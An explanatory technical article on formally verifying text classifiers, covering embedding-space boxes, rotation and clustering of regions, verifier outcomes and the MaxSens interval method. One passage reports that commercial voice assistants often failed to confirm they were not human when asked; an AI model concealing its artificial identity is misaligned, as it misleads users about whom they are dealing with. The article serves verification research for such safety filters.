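# Formal robustness verification of text classifiers: regions of embedding space and what a verified property means

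## What is checked when a text classifier is verified?

Formally verifying a neural network means trying to prove that every input in some set produces an output of a required kind. The idea comes from program verification, where a proof shows that code computes the function its author intended. For most neural networks, nobody can write that function down. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that recognising a cat in a picture and translating English into Hindi have no mathematical definition, which is why people train networks to do them. Researchers therefore prove narrower properties. The most studied is robustness, which requires that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged. A text classifier assigns a piece of text one of a few labels, so robustness here means, roughly, that a typo or a rewording does not change the label.

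Two applications recur in this work. The first is a chatbot that must disclose that it is a machine when a user asks. A 2018 California law forbids bots to mislead people about their artificial identity in commercial dealings or to influence a vote, and the chatbot rules in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act took effect in August 2026, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*. To answer the question, a chatbot must first recognize it, and people ask it in many ways. In *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, Gros, Li and Yu (2021) collected 2,720 utterances that call for disclosure, 3,400 that do not (many of them look-alikes such as "do you like robots?") and 680 ambiguous ones. When they tried 100 phrasings of the question on commercial assistants in January 2021, Amazon Alexa confirmed that it was not human 15 times and Google Assistant 35 times. An obvious fix is a small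 classifier that detects the question and triggers a scripted reply.

The other application is a filter for medical questions. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, give the example of a user who asks whether some painkillers are safe with a glass of wine. Users tend to overestimate chatbots' expertise, so a developer may want the system to recognise such a question and decline to answer. The dataset for this filter has 1,417 medical and 1,500 non-medical queries. In both applications, the more serious mistake is failing to recognise a question the filter should catch, so the researchers count unclear robot questions as positive.

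### From a sentence to a label

A first network, the encoder, turns a sentence such as "Are you a robot?" into a list of numbers called its embedding. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a software library for preparing text-verification problems, uses an encoder called Sentence-BERT. This encoder is a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, and is meant to place sentences of similar meaning close together. It produces 384 numbers for a sentence of any length, and the library can then compress them into a shorter list.

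A second network, the head, turns the embedding into one score per label. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, has a text benchmark called safeNLP that covers both applications. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes its heads, which take 30 numbers as input, have one hidden layer of 128 units, and output one score for "positive" and one for "negative". The hidden units apply ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative values with zero. The classifier chooses the label with the larger score. If "Are you a robot?" gets 2.1 for positive and −0.4 for negative, the classifier treats it as a question about identity.

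If the encoder is a function E and the head is a function N, the classifier is N(E(sentence)). The verifier usually receives only N, mainly because E is too large. A safeNLP head has 30 × 128 + 128 parameters in its first layer and 128 × 2 + 2 in its second, 4,226 in all, while the base version of BERT has about 110 million. In 2023, Casadio and colleagues put the limit of the best verifier at a few hundred thousand nodes. Nodes and parameters are different counts, but BERT was still clearly beyond that limit.

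Parameter count is not the only thing that makes a model hard to verify, though. The 2026 competition includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, more than BERT has. The transformer architecture itself seems to make verification harder. The competition's benchmark for vision transformers uses models with two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and the team that proposed it kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026), which verifies the heads of classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content, gives a reason: verifiers that scale at all use approximations, and the errors build up from layer to layer until, in a deep transformer, the final bounds are too loose to be informative.

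Studies differ in where they divide the encoder from the head. Many earlier studies start from word embeddings, where a fixed table supplies one vector per word, and verify the entire network above the table. The encoder is then only a table lookup, so the proof covers most of the classifier. However, this approach requires networks that are small by current standards.

When a classifier uses a sentence encoder, the encoder does most of the processing but is not covered by the proof. Suppose a verifier has proved that the head labels every vector in some region as positive. If a misspelling moves the embedding of "Are you a robot?" outside that region, the proof does not apply to the misspelled sentence. If the encoder places an unrelated sentence inside the region, the head will mislabel it. Kezins and colleagues list the lack of any guarantee about the encoder's internal behavior as a limitation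 of their method. There is also no general way to convert a vector back into a sentence, so when a verifier finds a vector with the wrong label, researchers cannot directly recover the text that would cause the error. Researchers call the mismatch between regions of vectors and sets of sentences the embedding gap.

### The property

A verifier needs a region and a label. The region is nearly always a box, also called a hyper-rectangle: the set of vectors whose every coordinate lies between a lower and an upper limit. For embeddings with m coordinates,

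X = { x : aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, m }.

An ε-cube is a box that extends the same distance ε from one embedding x̂ in every coordinate, with lower bounds aᵢ = x̂ᵢ − ε and upper bounds bᵢ = x̂ᵢ + ε. A semantic box instead encloses the embeddings of a sentence and of variants meant to keep its meaning.

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, state the verification problem in a form that most of the field shares. With f for the network under verification, here the head, the claim is

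for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

For a classifier that should answer with label c, the set Y contains the score vectors in which c comes out strictly ahead:

Y = { y : y_c > y_j for every other label j }.

One such claim, with its box and its label, is a property. It is convenient to fold the condition on Y into a single number, the margin, which is the score of the intended label minus the highest score of any other:

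margin(x) = f_c(x) − max over j ≠ c of f_j(x).

The property is true exactly when the margin is positive at every point of the box. A vector in the box with a margin of zero or less is a counterexample.

A proof can cover infinitely many vectors at once, as a small example shows. Suppose the embedding has two coordinates and the margin is 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, on the box where x₁ runs from 0.2 to 0.6 and x₂ from −0.1 to 0.3. The margin grows with x₁ and shrinks with x₂, so its lowest value is at x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.3, where it equals 0.5. Because this value is positive, one evaluation proves the property for the whole box. If the upper limit for x₂ rises to 0.5, the lowest margin becomes −0.1 and the corner (0.2, 0.5) is a counterexample. Kezins and colleagues verify their classifier heads the same way. Each head is a single linear layer followed by an increasing function, so checking the worst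 corner is enough to decide whether the property holds, and finding that corner takes one step per coordinate.

The shortcut does not work for a head with a hidden ReLU layer. Two ReLU units are enough to build the function |x|, whose lowest point on the interval from −1 to 1 is in the middle, not at either end. Verifiers for such heads therefore look for a lower bound on the margin across the box. The tool in *Veriphi* (2026) bounds each score separately and reports success when the lowest possible score of the right label exceeds the highest possible score of every other label. This condition is sufficient for a proof but stricter than the property itself. If the two scores are always t + 1 and t, with t anywhere from 0 to 2, their ranges overlap (1 to 3 and 0 to 2) even though the margin is always 1. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes the more direct method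 of bounding the margin itself.

### Proof and test

People usually judge a classifier by running it on examples it has not seen. Gros and colleagues' best learned classifier, built on BERT, correctly labelled 95.5% of 1,020 test utterances, but 89.5% of 370 fresh utterances from new crowd workers, some of whom were told to be creative. Its confident mistakes included "r u an machine". Such figures measure accuracy on the tested utterances and give only an estimate for others.

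Testing can refute a property with one failure, but it cannot prove the property however many tests pass. A box with 30 coordinates has 2³⁰ corners, over a billion, and testing all of them would still miss the interior, where a ReLU head may perform worst. A proof covers every point in the box, but its guarantee stops at the edge, and the boxes in any study cover only part of the embedding space. Casadio and colleagues observe that a chatbot subject to a disclosure law would in theory have to recognise the question with 100% accuracy. Proofs over boxes do not guarantee that, though they do give certainty about many vectors that no test set contains. How useful this is depends on whether the embeddings of real sentences fall inside the boxes.

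### The answers a verifier can give

A run can end with "holds", which means the tool has a proof for the entire box, or "violated", which means it has a counterexample. It can also end with "unknown", typically because the tool has computed an over-approximation, a set that contains all possible outputs of the network and perhaps some impossible ones. If part of that set has the wrong label, the result may not show whether any real output does. The run can also hit its time limit, which is 20 seconds per property in safeNLP. In that case, a longer run or a different tool might still prove the property or find a counterexample.

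A verifier is sound if every property it reports as holding is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every property correctly and never returns "unknown". A complete verifier can therefore still time out. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a description of completeness by the developers of the verifier PyRAT that includes the same time condition. VNN-COMP's scoring reflects how much worse the field considers a wrong answer than no answer: a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

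Papers report these outcomes in different words, and some of the words look like their own opposites. The cause is that many tools do not receive the property itself. They receive a description of a counterexample, and search for a vector that fits it:

some x in X has f_j(x) ≥ f_c(x) for some other label j.

If no vector satisfies this description, the result is UNSAT (unsatisfiable) and the property is proved. SAT (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists, so the classifier does not have the property. Other papers describe the outcome in terms of the property. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), for instance, the verifier Marabou returns a formal guarantee, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

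| Source | Property proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | holds | violated | unknown |
| Ladner and colleagues | unsat | sat | unknown, timeout or error |
| Kezins and colleagues, for boxes | UNSAT | SAT | does not arise |
| Casadio and colleagues, in *NLP Verification* | false | true | unknown |
| *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* | 1 | −1 | 0 |
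| *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* | formal guarantee | counterexample | inconclusive |

Even within one paper, the meaning of "true" can change. Casadio and colleagues define "true" to mean that an input with the described output exists. If the described output is a wrong label, that input is a counterexample. A few lines later they write that incomplete verifiers return "true" or "unknown", where "true" must mean that the property is proved. When they count results, they score a proof as 1 and anything else as 0, so counterexamples, unknowns and timeouts all get the same score. In its image experiments, *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) similarly counts any run longer than 120 seconds as a failure.

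## How is the region around a text drawn?

Someone has to choose a box before a verifier can run. In image verification the usual choice is a small cube around a picture, since slightly changed pixel values still make a picture. Text has no such natural neighbourhood, because most vectors near a sentence's embedding don't correspond to any sentence. Researchers have therefore tried several kinds of box, from a cube around one embedding to a box around a whole class. Much of this work for sentence encoders went into the library ANTONIO. According to Casadio and colleagues, it takes labelled sentences, draws the boxes, trains the heads, and saves the boxes and heads in the file formats that the competition's verifiers read.

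### Boxes around one sentence

Drawing an ε-cube requires only an embedding and a value for ε. The cube has the same width in every direction, regardless of which changes preserve the sentence's meaning. Choosing ε is also difficult. *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022) reports a distance of 0.05 between the closest sentences in the R-U-A-Robot data, but the largest ε its verifier could handle was 0.001.

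A semantic box starts from variants of the sentence. ANTONIO generates character-level variants that imitate typing errors by inserting, deleting, repeating or swapping a letter, or replacing one with its neighbour on the keyboard. It changes only words of three or more letters and leaves the first and last letters alone. "Are you a robot?" becomes "Are you a robt?" or "Are you a ronot?". Word-level variants drop or repeat a word, reorder neighbouring words, change the tense or number of a verb, or add a negation. Dropping a word turns "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" into "Can u tell if you are a chatbot?".

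In *NLP Verification*, Casadio and colleagues used two language models to generate sentence-level variants. Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 trained to rewrite sentences, and Vicuna is a chatbot that they asked to rephrase each sentence five times. Such rewriting can turn "How long will I be contagious?" into "Will I be contagious for long?"

Whether an edit keeps the label depends on the task. Adding "not" to a question about being a chatbot doesn't change what it is about, but in the medical data, negation turns "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee", so the researchers did not use it there. If a variant changes the meaning, the box still expands to include it.

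Once the variants have embeddings, the box follows from a minimum and a maximum in each coordinate. Write x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽q⁾ for the embeddings of the sentence and its variants. For each coordinate i,

aᵢ = min over k of xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ and bᵢ = max over k of xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾.

If three two-dimensional embeddings are (0.1, 0.2), (0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4), each coordinate ranges from 0.1 to 0.4. The box around them is therefore a square with sides of 0.3 and an area of 0.09.

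A sentence and its six word-level variants give seven embeddings, and one box encloses them all. Drawing a box for every positive sentence in the R-U-A-Robot data, counting ambiguous ones as positive, gives 3,400 boxes. ANTONIO draws separate boxes for character-, word- and sentence-level variants. In later experiments, Casadio and colleagues mixed all three types, with 16 variants per sentence.

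A sentence lies at the centre of its ε-cube but usually on the surface of its semantic box. A box with 30 coordinates has 60 faces, and each face contains at least one of the seven embeddings used to build the box, so the original sentence is very likely to lie on some of them. If a new typo moves the sentence's embedding even slightly outward from one of those faces, the new embedding falls outside the box.

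### Convex hulls and rotated boxes

A bounding box also includes corners that may be far from the embedding of any text. In the example, the corner (0.1, 0.4) is 0.2 away from the nearest of the three embeddings. Suppose the margin is 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, as in the earlier linear-head example. The three embeddings have margins of 0.6, 1.1 and 0.6, so the head labels all three texts correctly. At the corner, which the formula added, the margin is exactly 0. This counts as a counterexample, so the property is false.

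The convex hull avoids this. It is the smallest region that contains the given points and every straight line between any two points of the region. Here it is a triangle with an area of 0.025, less than a third of the square's, and the margin inside it never drops below 0.6. But the number of steps needed to construct the hull of p points in m dimensions grows like p to the power m/2. In 2022, Casadio and colleagues wanted a hull around 1,904 positive training questions with 384 coordinates each, and 1,904¹⁹² has 630 digits. They also tried a faster algorithm that approximates the hull from the inside, but the result contained almost none of the points.

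Another option is a zonotope, a shape built by adding line segments to a centre point. It fits more tightly than a box and takes only about m × p steps to construct. However, Casadio and colleagues note that all leading verifiers accept boxes as input regions, but most do not accept zonotopes.

So researchers keep the box and turn the axes. A box fits badly when the embeddings run diagonally across the coordinates, and singular value decomposition finds axes that follow the data better. One writes the embeddings as the rows of a matrix X and factors it as

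X = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data spread along them. Multiplying X by V gives the coordinates of every embedding along these directions. The minimum-and-maximum formula then applies to these coordinates as before.

In the example, the new directions are the two diagonals, and the new coordinates are (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The first runs from 0.3/√2 to 0.8/√2 and the second from −0.1/√2 to 0.1/√2. The area of the box falls from 0.09 to 0.05. The lowest margin in the rotated box is 0.35, so the property now holds.

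The head has to work in the new coordinates too. Its first layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights. Write x̃ = Vᵀx for the rotated embedding. Because V is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), VVᵀ is the identity matrix and x = Vx̃. Therefore

Wx + b = (WV)x̃ + b.

Replacing W with WV keeps the first layer's outputs the same, so the later layers need no change. Kezins and colleagues convert the weights of their prompt classifiers this way and note that the step is exact, though a computer will still round the numbers. ANTONIO rotates the data before training, so its heads learn their weights in the rotated coordinates.

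The rotation changes the region but not the classifier. In the example, the rotated box contains (0.45, 0.35), which is outside the original square, and excludes the troublesome corner. A proof for one box therefore does not carry over to the other.

Kezins and colleagues write that the rotation minimises the volume of the box, which is often roughly true but not guaranteed. For example, four points at the corners of a square centred on the origin are equally spread in all directions, so the decomposition could return axes at 45 degrees to the sides. The box along those axes has twice the area of the square.

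ANTONIO rotates the whole data set once and draws all its boxes along the same axes, so the axes fit any one sentence's variants only approximately. Fitting them to the seven embeddings alone would make the box too narrow. Seven points span at most seven of the 30 dimensions, so the box would have zero width in at least 23 directions.

### Boxes around a class

A developer who wants a chatbot to recognise every question about its identity might prefer one box around all of them. Casadio and colleagues tried this in 2022, but the plain box around the positive training questions also contained 7% of the negative test questions. Such a box is useless for verification because the embedding of any negative question inside it is a counterexample if the head labels that question correctly. They compared two remedies, each with and without rotation.

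| Box | Positive training questions inside | Positive test questions inside | Negative test questions inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 74.3% | 7.3% |
| Rotated | 100% | 54.9% | 0.8% |
| Plain, shrunk | 8.2% | 5.2% | 0% |
| Rotated, shrunk | 79.7% | 39.5% | 0% |
| 29 plain cluster boxes | 100% | 15.2% | 0% |
| 4 rotated cluster boxes | 100% | 36.5% | 0% |

Shrinking cuts the box until it contains no known sentence of the other class. Casadio and colleagues give the algorithm in *NLP Verification*. For each unwanted sentence inside the box, the algorithm finds the nearer of the two limits in each coordinate and counts how many wanted sentences would fall outside the box if that limit moved just past the unwanted one. It then moves the limit that would exclude the fewest wanted sentences.

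Suppose an unwanted sentence has the embedding (0.22, 0.36), inside the earlier square. To exclude it, the algorithm can move the nearer limit in either coordinate. Raising the first coordinate's limit from 0.1 to above 0.22 would lose two of the three wanted sentences. Lowering the second coordinate's limit from 0.4 to below 0.36 would lose only one, so the algorithm makes that cut. The rotated box needs no cut because the unwanted sentence is already outside it. Rotation also kept more of the wanted sentences in the real data, where the shrunk box contained 8.2% of the positive training questions without rotation and 79.7% with it.

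Casadio and colleagues warn that variants of the excluded sentence may stay inside the shrunk box, and that if the network labels those variants correctly, no verifier can prove the property. The problem seems worse than they describe, because the algorithm moves the limit past the unwanted embedding by only e⁻¹⁰⁰, a distance far too small to make a meaningful difference to the head's scores. Those scores change continuously, so if the head clearly labels the excluded sentence as negative, it gives the same label to the vectors just across the new boundary. After the last cut, some of those vectors are still in the box, and they are counterexamples. A box shrunk this way can therefore have the property only if the head mislabels the last excluded sentence, or very nearly does. This may help explain why none of the shrunk class boxes in *NLP Verification* passed. An obvious repair would be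 to leave a wider gap, though this would exclude more wanted sentences.

Clustering splits the class into groups of nearby embeddings and draws a box around each group. Casadio and colleagues use k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a number of groups fixed in advance. In 2022 they needed 29 groups to exclude all the negative questions with plain boxes, but only 4 with rotated ones. Clustering does not guarantee that every unwanted sentence falls outside the boxes, so they later combined it with shrinking.

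Kezins and colleagues prefer HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and requires a minimum group size but not the number of groups. This suits their data because they do not know in advance how many kinds of harmful prompt it contains. They also fit a separate rotation to each cluster, whereas ANTONIO uses one rotation for all the data.

Splitting a class also has a drawback, since the space between the groups is no longer in any box. The 29 plain cluster boxes together contained 15.2% of the positive test questions, while the single plain box contained 74.3%.

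### How large is a box?

The width of a box in one coordinate says little about how far the box extends. In a cube with m coordinates, the distance from the centre to a corner is

√(ε² + … + ε²) = ε√m.

For ε = 0.05 and m = 384, the distance from the sentence's embedding to each corner of the cube is 0.05 × √384, or about 0.98. The sentence encoder in these studies, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, outputs a normalized vector according to Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (mirror)*, so every sentence's embedding has length 1. The corners are therefore almost as far from the embedding as the embedding is from the origin.

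A vector of length 1 with 384 coordinates has a typical coordinate size of about 1/√384, or 0.051. With ε = 0.05, the cube therefore lets every coordinate change at once by about that much, enough to shrink a typical coordinate almost to zero or nearly double it. Most of the resulting vectors cannot come from any sentence, because the encoder only produces vectors of length 1. The corners of the cube, for example, have a squared length of 1.96 on average, which corresponds to a length of 1.4.

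One way to choose ε is to measure distances between texts. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes such a measurement for checking whether an encoder is stable under paraphrase. It uses one list of edits that keep a text's meaning (synonyms, harmless typos) and another of edits that change it (a different name or quantity, a negation). It then compares the distance from the text to the furthest meaning-preserving edit with the distance to the nearest meaning-changing edit. If the second distance is larger, a ball around the text with a radius between the two separates the lists. The lists would have to fit the task, because the paper treats negation as changing the meaning, whereas the robot-question boxes include negated variants.

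A cube with ε equal to the radius of such a ball contains the whole ball, but with 384 coordinates, the cube's corners are 19.6 times as far from the center as the ball's surface. The cube could easily include meaning-changing edits that the ball excludes.

Volume, another common measure of size, is also hard to interpret, but for a different reason. Casadio and colleagues report average volumes for 30-dimensional boxes. The last column of the table below gives the 30th root of each average, which is the side length of a cube with the same volume.

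| Boxes for robot questions | Number | Average volume | Side of an equal cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole class, shrunk | 1 | 7.55 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.46 |
| 50 clusters | 50 | 1.02 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.29 |
| 250 clusters | 250 | 6.42 × 10⁻²² | 0.20 |
| Character-level variants | 3,400 | 1.54 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.10 |
| Word-level variants | 3,400 | 1.28 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.10 |
| ε-cubes, ε = 0.05 | 3,400 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.10 |
| ε-cubes, ε = 0.005 | 3,400 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.01 |

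The class box has more than 10¹⁹ times the volume of an average word-level box, but a cube with the class box's volume is only about 4.6 times as wide as a cube with the word-level box's volume. The semantic boxes and the larger ε-cubes have nearly the same volume, so any difference in how often verifiers succeed on them must come mainly from shape and position. A semantic box is wide in the directions in which the variants differ and narrow in the others.

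### Fewer coordinates

The boxes in the last table have 30 coordinates because Casadio and colleagues first compress the embeddings by principal component analysis. This method subtracts the average embedding μ and keeps only the directions in which the data vary most. If the rows of a matrix P are the 30 directions kept, an embedding x becomes

z = P(x − μ).

According to the paper on ANTONIO, reducing the number of coordinates speeds up training and verification and reduces the verifier's over-approximation. In 2022, Casadio and colleagues could not verify any of their class or cluster boxes with 384 coordinates, but they verified two small ones after cutting the number to 30. With fewer coordinates, the same ε also puts the corners of a box closer to its centre. At ε = 0.05, a corner is 0.98 from the centre with 384 coordinates and 0.27 with 30, so values of ε from different studies are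 not comparable unless the number of coordinates is the same.

Compression changes the claim in a way that rotation does not, because it throws information away. The verifier proves that the head gives the intended label to every z in a box Z. In terms of the original embeddings, the claim is

for every x with P(x − μ) in Z, the head labels P(x − μ) as intended.

This set of embeddings has limits in 30 directions and none in the other 354. Including those 354 directions makes the region much larger but requires no extra proof, because the head receives no information about them. The compression step is now part of the classifier, so the proof applies to a system that compresses each embedding and then uses this head, not to a head that uses all 384 numbers.

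If a question about identity and an unrelated question differ only in the discarded directions, they get the same 30 numbers, so no head can distinguish them and every box that contains one contains the other. Losing this information seems to do only modest harm in practice, at least to ordinary accuracy. The 30-coordinate head in *NLP Verification* labelled 93.6% of the robot test questions correctly, compared with 95–96% for the 2022 heads, which were also larger.

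## How does MaxSens prove that a label cannot change?

A verifier has to show that the head's margin is positive at every point of the box. MaxSens, one of the simplest verifiers, does this by calculating limits on the head's output. It starts with the range of each input coordinate, works out a range for every unit in the first layer, uses those ranges to find ranges for the next layer, and continues to the output. If the final range contains only positive margins, the label cannot change within the box.

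Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) proposed the method for neural networks in general in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, and their main application was a robotic arm. They did not name the method, but Liu and colleagues call it MaxSens in their survey, after "maximum sensitivity", its central quantity. It works with any activation function that never decreases as its input grows, such as ReLU, tanh or the logistic function.

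### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper limit. Take one unit of a linear layer with weights w₁, …, wₘ and bias b, and suppose that each input xₖ lies between lₖ and uₖ. The unit computes

z = w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ + b.

Where a weight is positive, the smallest input gives the smallest z. Where it is negative, the largest input does. Writing wₖ⁺ for max(wₖ, 0) and wₖ⁻ for min(wₖ, 0), the limits are

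lowest z = b + Σₖ (wₖ⁺lₖ + wₖ⁻uₖ)

highest z = b + Σₖ (wₖ⁺uₖ + wₖ⁻lₖ).

This is the same worst-corner calculation that decides whether the property holds for a purely linear head. MaxSens then applies the activation function σ, which never decreases, so the range from the lowest to the highest z becomes the range from σ(lowest z) to σ(highest z). For example, ReLU turns the range −1 to 2 into 0 to 2.

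For a single unit in the first layer, these limits are exact because some point of the input box reaches each of them. The error arises in the next layer, where the ranges of the hidden units form a new box. The formula treats every point of that box as possible, even though many combinations of hidden values may never occur.

The last layer is usually linear and produces one score per label. Subtracting the weights and bias of the rival label from those of the intended label gives a single linear unit that computes the margin between the two scores, and the interval formula then bounds that margin directly. A classifier with more than two labels needs one such unit for each rival.

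### An example with three hidden units

Suppose a head has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both lie between −1 and 1, and three hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(−x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₂ + 1)

margin = 1.3 − h₁ − h₂ + 0.2h₃.

The property is true. The sum h₁ + h₂ equals |x₁|, which is at most 1, and h₃ is at least 0, so the margin is at least 1.3 − 1 = 0.3. It reaches this minimum at (1, −1) and (−1, −1).

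Interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 1 for h₁, 0 to 1 for h₂ and 0 to 2 for h₃. The lowest margin is then

1.3 − 1 − 1 + 0.2 × 0 = −0.7.

This is negative, so there is no proof. To reach −0.7, h₁ and h₂ would both have to be 1, which is impossible because h₁ is 1 only when x₁ = 1 and h₂ is 1 only when x₁ = −1. The calculation includes −0.7 anyway because, after the first layer, it keeps a separate range for each unit and loses the information that both depend on x₁.

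Cutting the box in two at x₁ = 0 solves the problem.

| Range of | Whole box | x₁ from −1 to 0 | x₁ from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| h₂ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| h₃ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Margin | −0.7 to 1.7 | 0.3 to 1.7 | 0.3 to 1.7 |

Every input lies in one half or the other, and the margin is positive on both, so the two calculations together prove the property for the whole box.

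The cut works well here because one of the two conflicting units is constant on each half. Usually a cut only reduces the error. Suppose two hidden units both equal x₁ + 2 and the margin is 0.1 plus the first minus the second. The true margin is always 0.1, but interval arithmetic gives −1.9 as its lowest value on the whole box. On a cell of width w it gives 0.1 − w, so a proof requires cells narrower than 0.1, which means at least 21 cells for a single coordinate.

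Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018) prove a general version of this relationship in *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*. The excess width of the output range is at most the width of the cell times a constant that depends on the size of the network's weights and the steepness of its activation functions. A fine enough grid can therefore prove any true property of this kind, because the property's margin has a positive minimum over the box and narrow enough cells make the excess width smaller than that minimum. This is difficult in practice because a fine grid has many cells.

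### Maximum sensitivity and the grid

The 2017 paper describes the calculation in terms of cubes. For a network F, an input x and a distance δ, the maximum sensitivity is the furthest that any output can move when no input coordinate moves by more than δ. Writing ‖v‖ for the largest absolute coordinate of a vector v,

S(x, δ) = max ‖F(x + Δx) − F(x)‖ over all Δx with ‖Δx‖ ≤ δ.

The algorithm works through the network one layer at a time:

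1. Run the layer on the centre of the cube and record the value of each unit.
2. Find the lowest and highest value that each unit can take when the layer's inputs vary within the cube.
3. For each unit, take the larger of the two distances from its value at the centre.
4. Pass the largest of these distances on as δ for the next layer, with the recorded values as the new centre.

In the three-unit example, the centre of the box is (0, 0) and δ is 1. The hidden units have the values 0, 0 and 1 at the centre, and each can move by at most 1. The margin is 1.5 at the centre. By the layer-by-layer calculation, it can move by up to 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2, which gives a range of −0.7 to 3.7. The margin actually stays between 0.3 and 1.7, so the true maximum sensitivity is only 1.2. The paper presents the calculated result as the maximum sensitivity, but for a network with several layers it is only an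 upper limit, which is enough for a proof.

The upper end of the range is 3.7, compared with 1.7 from interval arithmetic, because the cube around the hidden values extends from −1 to 1 for h₁ and h₂, even though ReLU never outputs negative values.

To reduce the error, Xiang and colleagues cover the input box with a grid of equal cubes. For each cube they run the network on its centre cᵢ and calculate the sensitivity there. The outputs of that cube must lie within S(cᵢ, δ) of F(cᵢ), using the calculated upper limit for S. The union of these output sets,

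Ỹ = ⋃ᵢ { y : ‖y − F(cᵢ)‖ ≤ S(cᵢ, δ) },

therefore contains every output that the box can produce. The last step compares Ỹ with Y, the set of allowed outputs.

The algorithm first runs the network on all the centres. If a centre inside the box produces a forbidden output, it returns "unsafe", and that centre is a real counterexample. If Ỹ lies entirely within Y, it returns "safe", which is a proof. Otherwise it returns "uncertain", and the user can try again with a finer grid.

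Using one distance for a whole layer makes the bounds looser than they need to be. With four cubes in the three-unit example, δ is 0.5. In the cube where x₁ runs from 0 to 1 and x₂ from −1 to 0, h₂ is always 0, but the method lets it vary by 0.5 like the other units, and the lowest margin comes out at −0.2. With 16 cubes, the lowest margin over the whole grid is 0.05, which proves that the label cannot change, but interval arithmetic needed only two cells.

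The 2017 paper tested the method on networks with two inputs and a single hidden layer of five units. On a network with random weights, the method could not decide whether a safety property held when it used 15 cells, but it proved the property with 60. The robotic-arm network predicted the position of the arm's end from its two joint angles. The researchers trained it on angles between 75° and 105° and wanted to show that its predictions stayed within a safe region for angles between 60° and 120°. With δ = 0.05, the method returned "uncertain". None of 5,000 random inputs gave an unsafe output, but this did not prove that every input was safe. The researchers obtained a proof with δ = 0.02, which took 729 cells according to their 2018 paper.

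### The version in NeuralVerification.jl

Liu and colleagues wrote NeuralVerification.jl, a library in the programming language Julia, to accompany their survey. They wanted readable versions of the algorithms they describe, and some differ from the originals. Their version of MaxSens keeps the grid but draws tighter boxes around each layer's outputs.

The survey describes three ways to draw such a box. The original method centres it on the recorded values and extends it by the same distance for every unit. The second keeps the centre but gives each unit its own distance. The third drops the centre and uses the lower and upper limits from interval arithmetic. A shared distance saves memory because one number replaces a list, but the library stores the full box anyway, so it would gain little. A setting called "tight" switches between the other two methods. According to SISL's *Solvers*, the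 reference page from the Stanford laboratory that hosts the library, this setting is off by default, so an ordinary run uses centred boxes with a separate distance for each unit.

In the three-unit example, both options prove the property with the same two cells. A developer's blog post, Nextjournal's *Week #3*, shows how much the choice can matter in larger networks. It compares the widths of the output ranges for MaxSens with centred boxes, for plain interval arithmetic and for zonotopes, which preserve some of the relationships between units. MaxSens ran without a grid in this comparison because of a bug in the library's code for splitting the input box.

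| Network | MaxSens, centred boxes | Interval arithmetic | Zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, one hidden layer of 25 units | 665 | 634 | 229 |
| Digit classifier, one hidden layer of 100 units | 1,281 | 1,212 | 302 |
| Aircraft network, six hidden layers of 50 units | 534,084 | 9,068 | 333 |

With one hidden layer, the centred boxes make the output range about 5% wider than interval arithmetic does. With six, they make it 59 times as wide, because each layer enlarges the error from the previous one. The safeNLP heads have one hidden layer, so the choice between the two versions of MaxSens probably makes little difference for them. But the gap between intervals and zonotopes is already large at that depth. Most of the error comes from treating the hidden units as independent, which both versions do.

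### The number of cells

Cutting every coordinate in half splits a box with d coordinates into 2ᵈ cells. For the two-input networks in the early experiments, that is four cells. Sentence embeddings have many more coordinates, so the same cut produces far more cells.

| Coordinates | Cells with 2 parts per coordinate | Cells with 4 parts per coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 30 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
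| 384 | 3.9 × 10¹¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10²³¹ |

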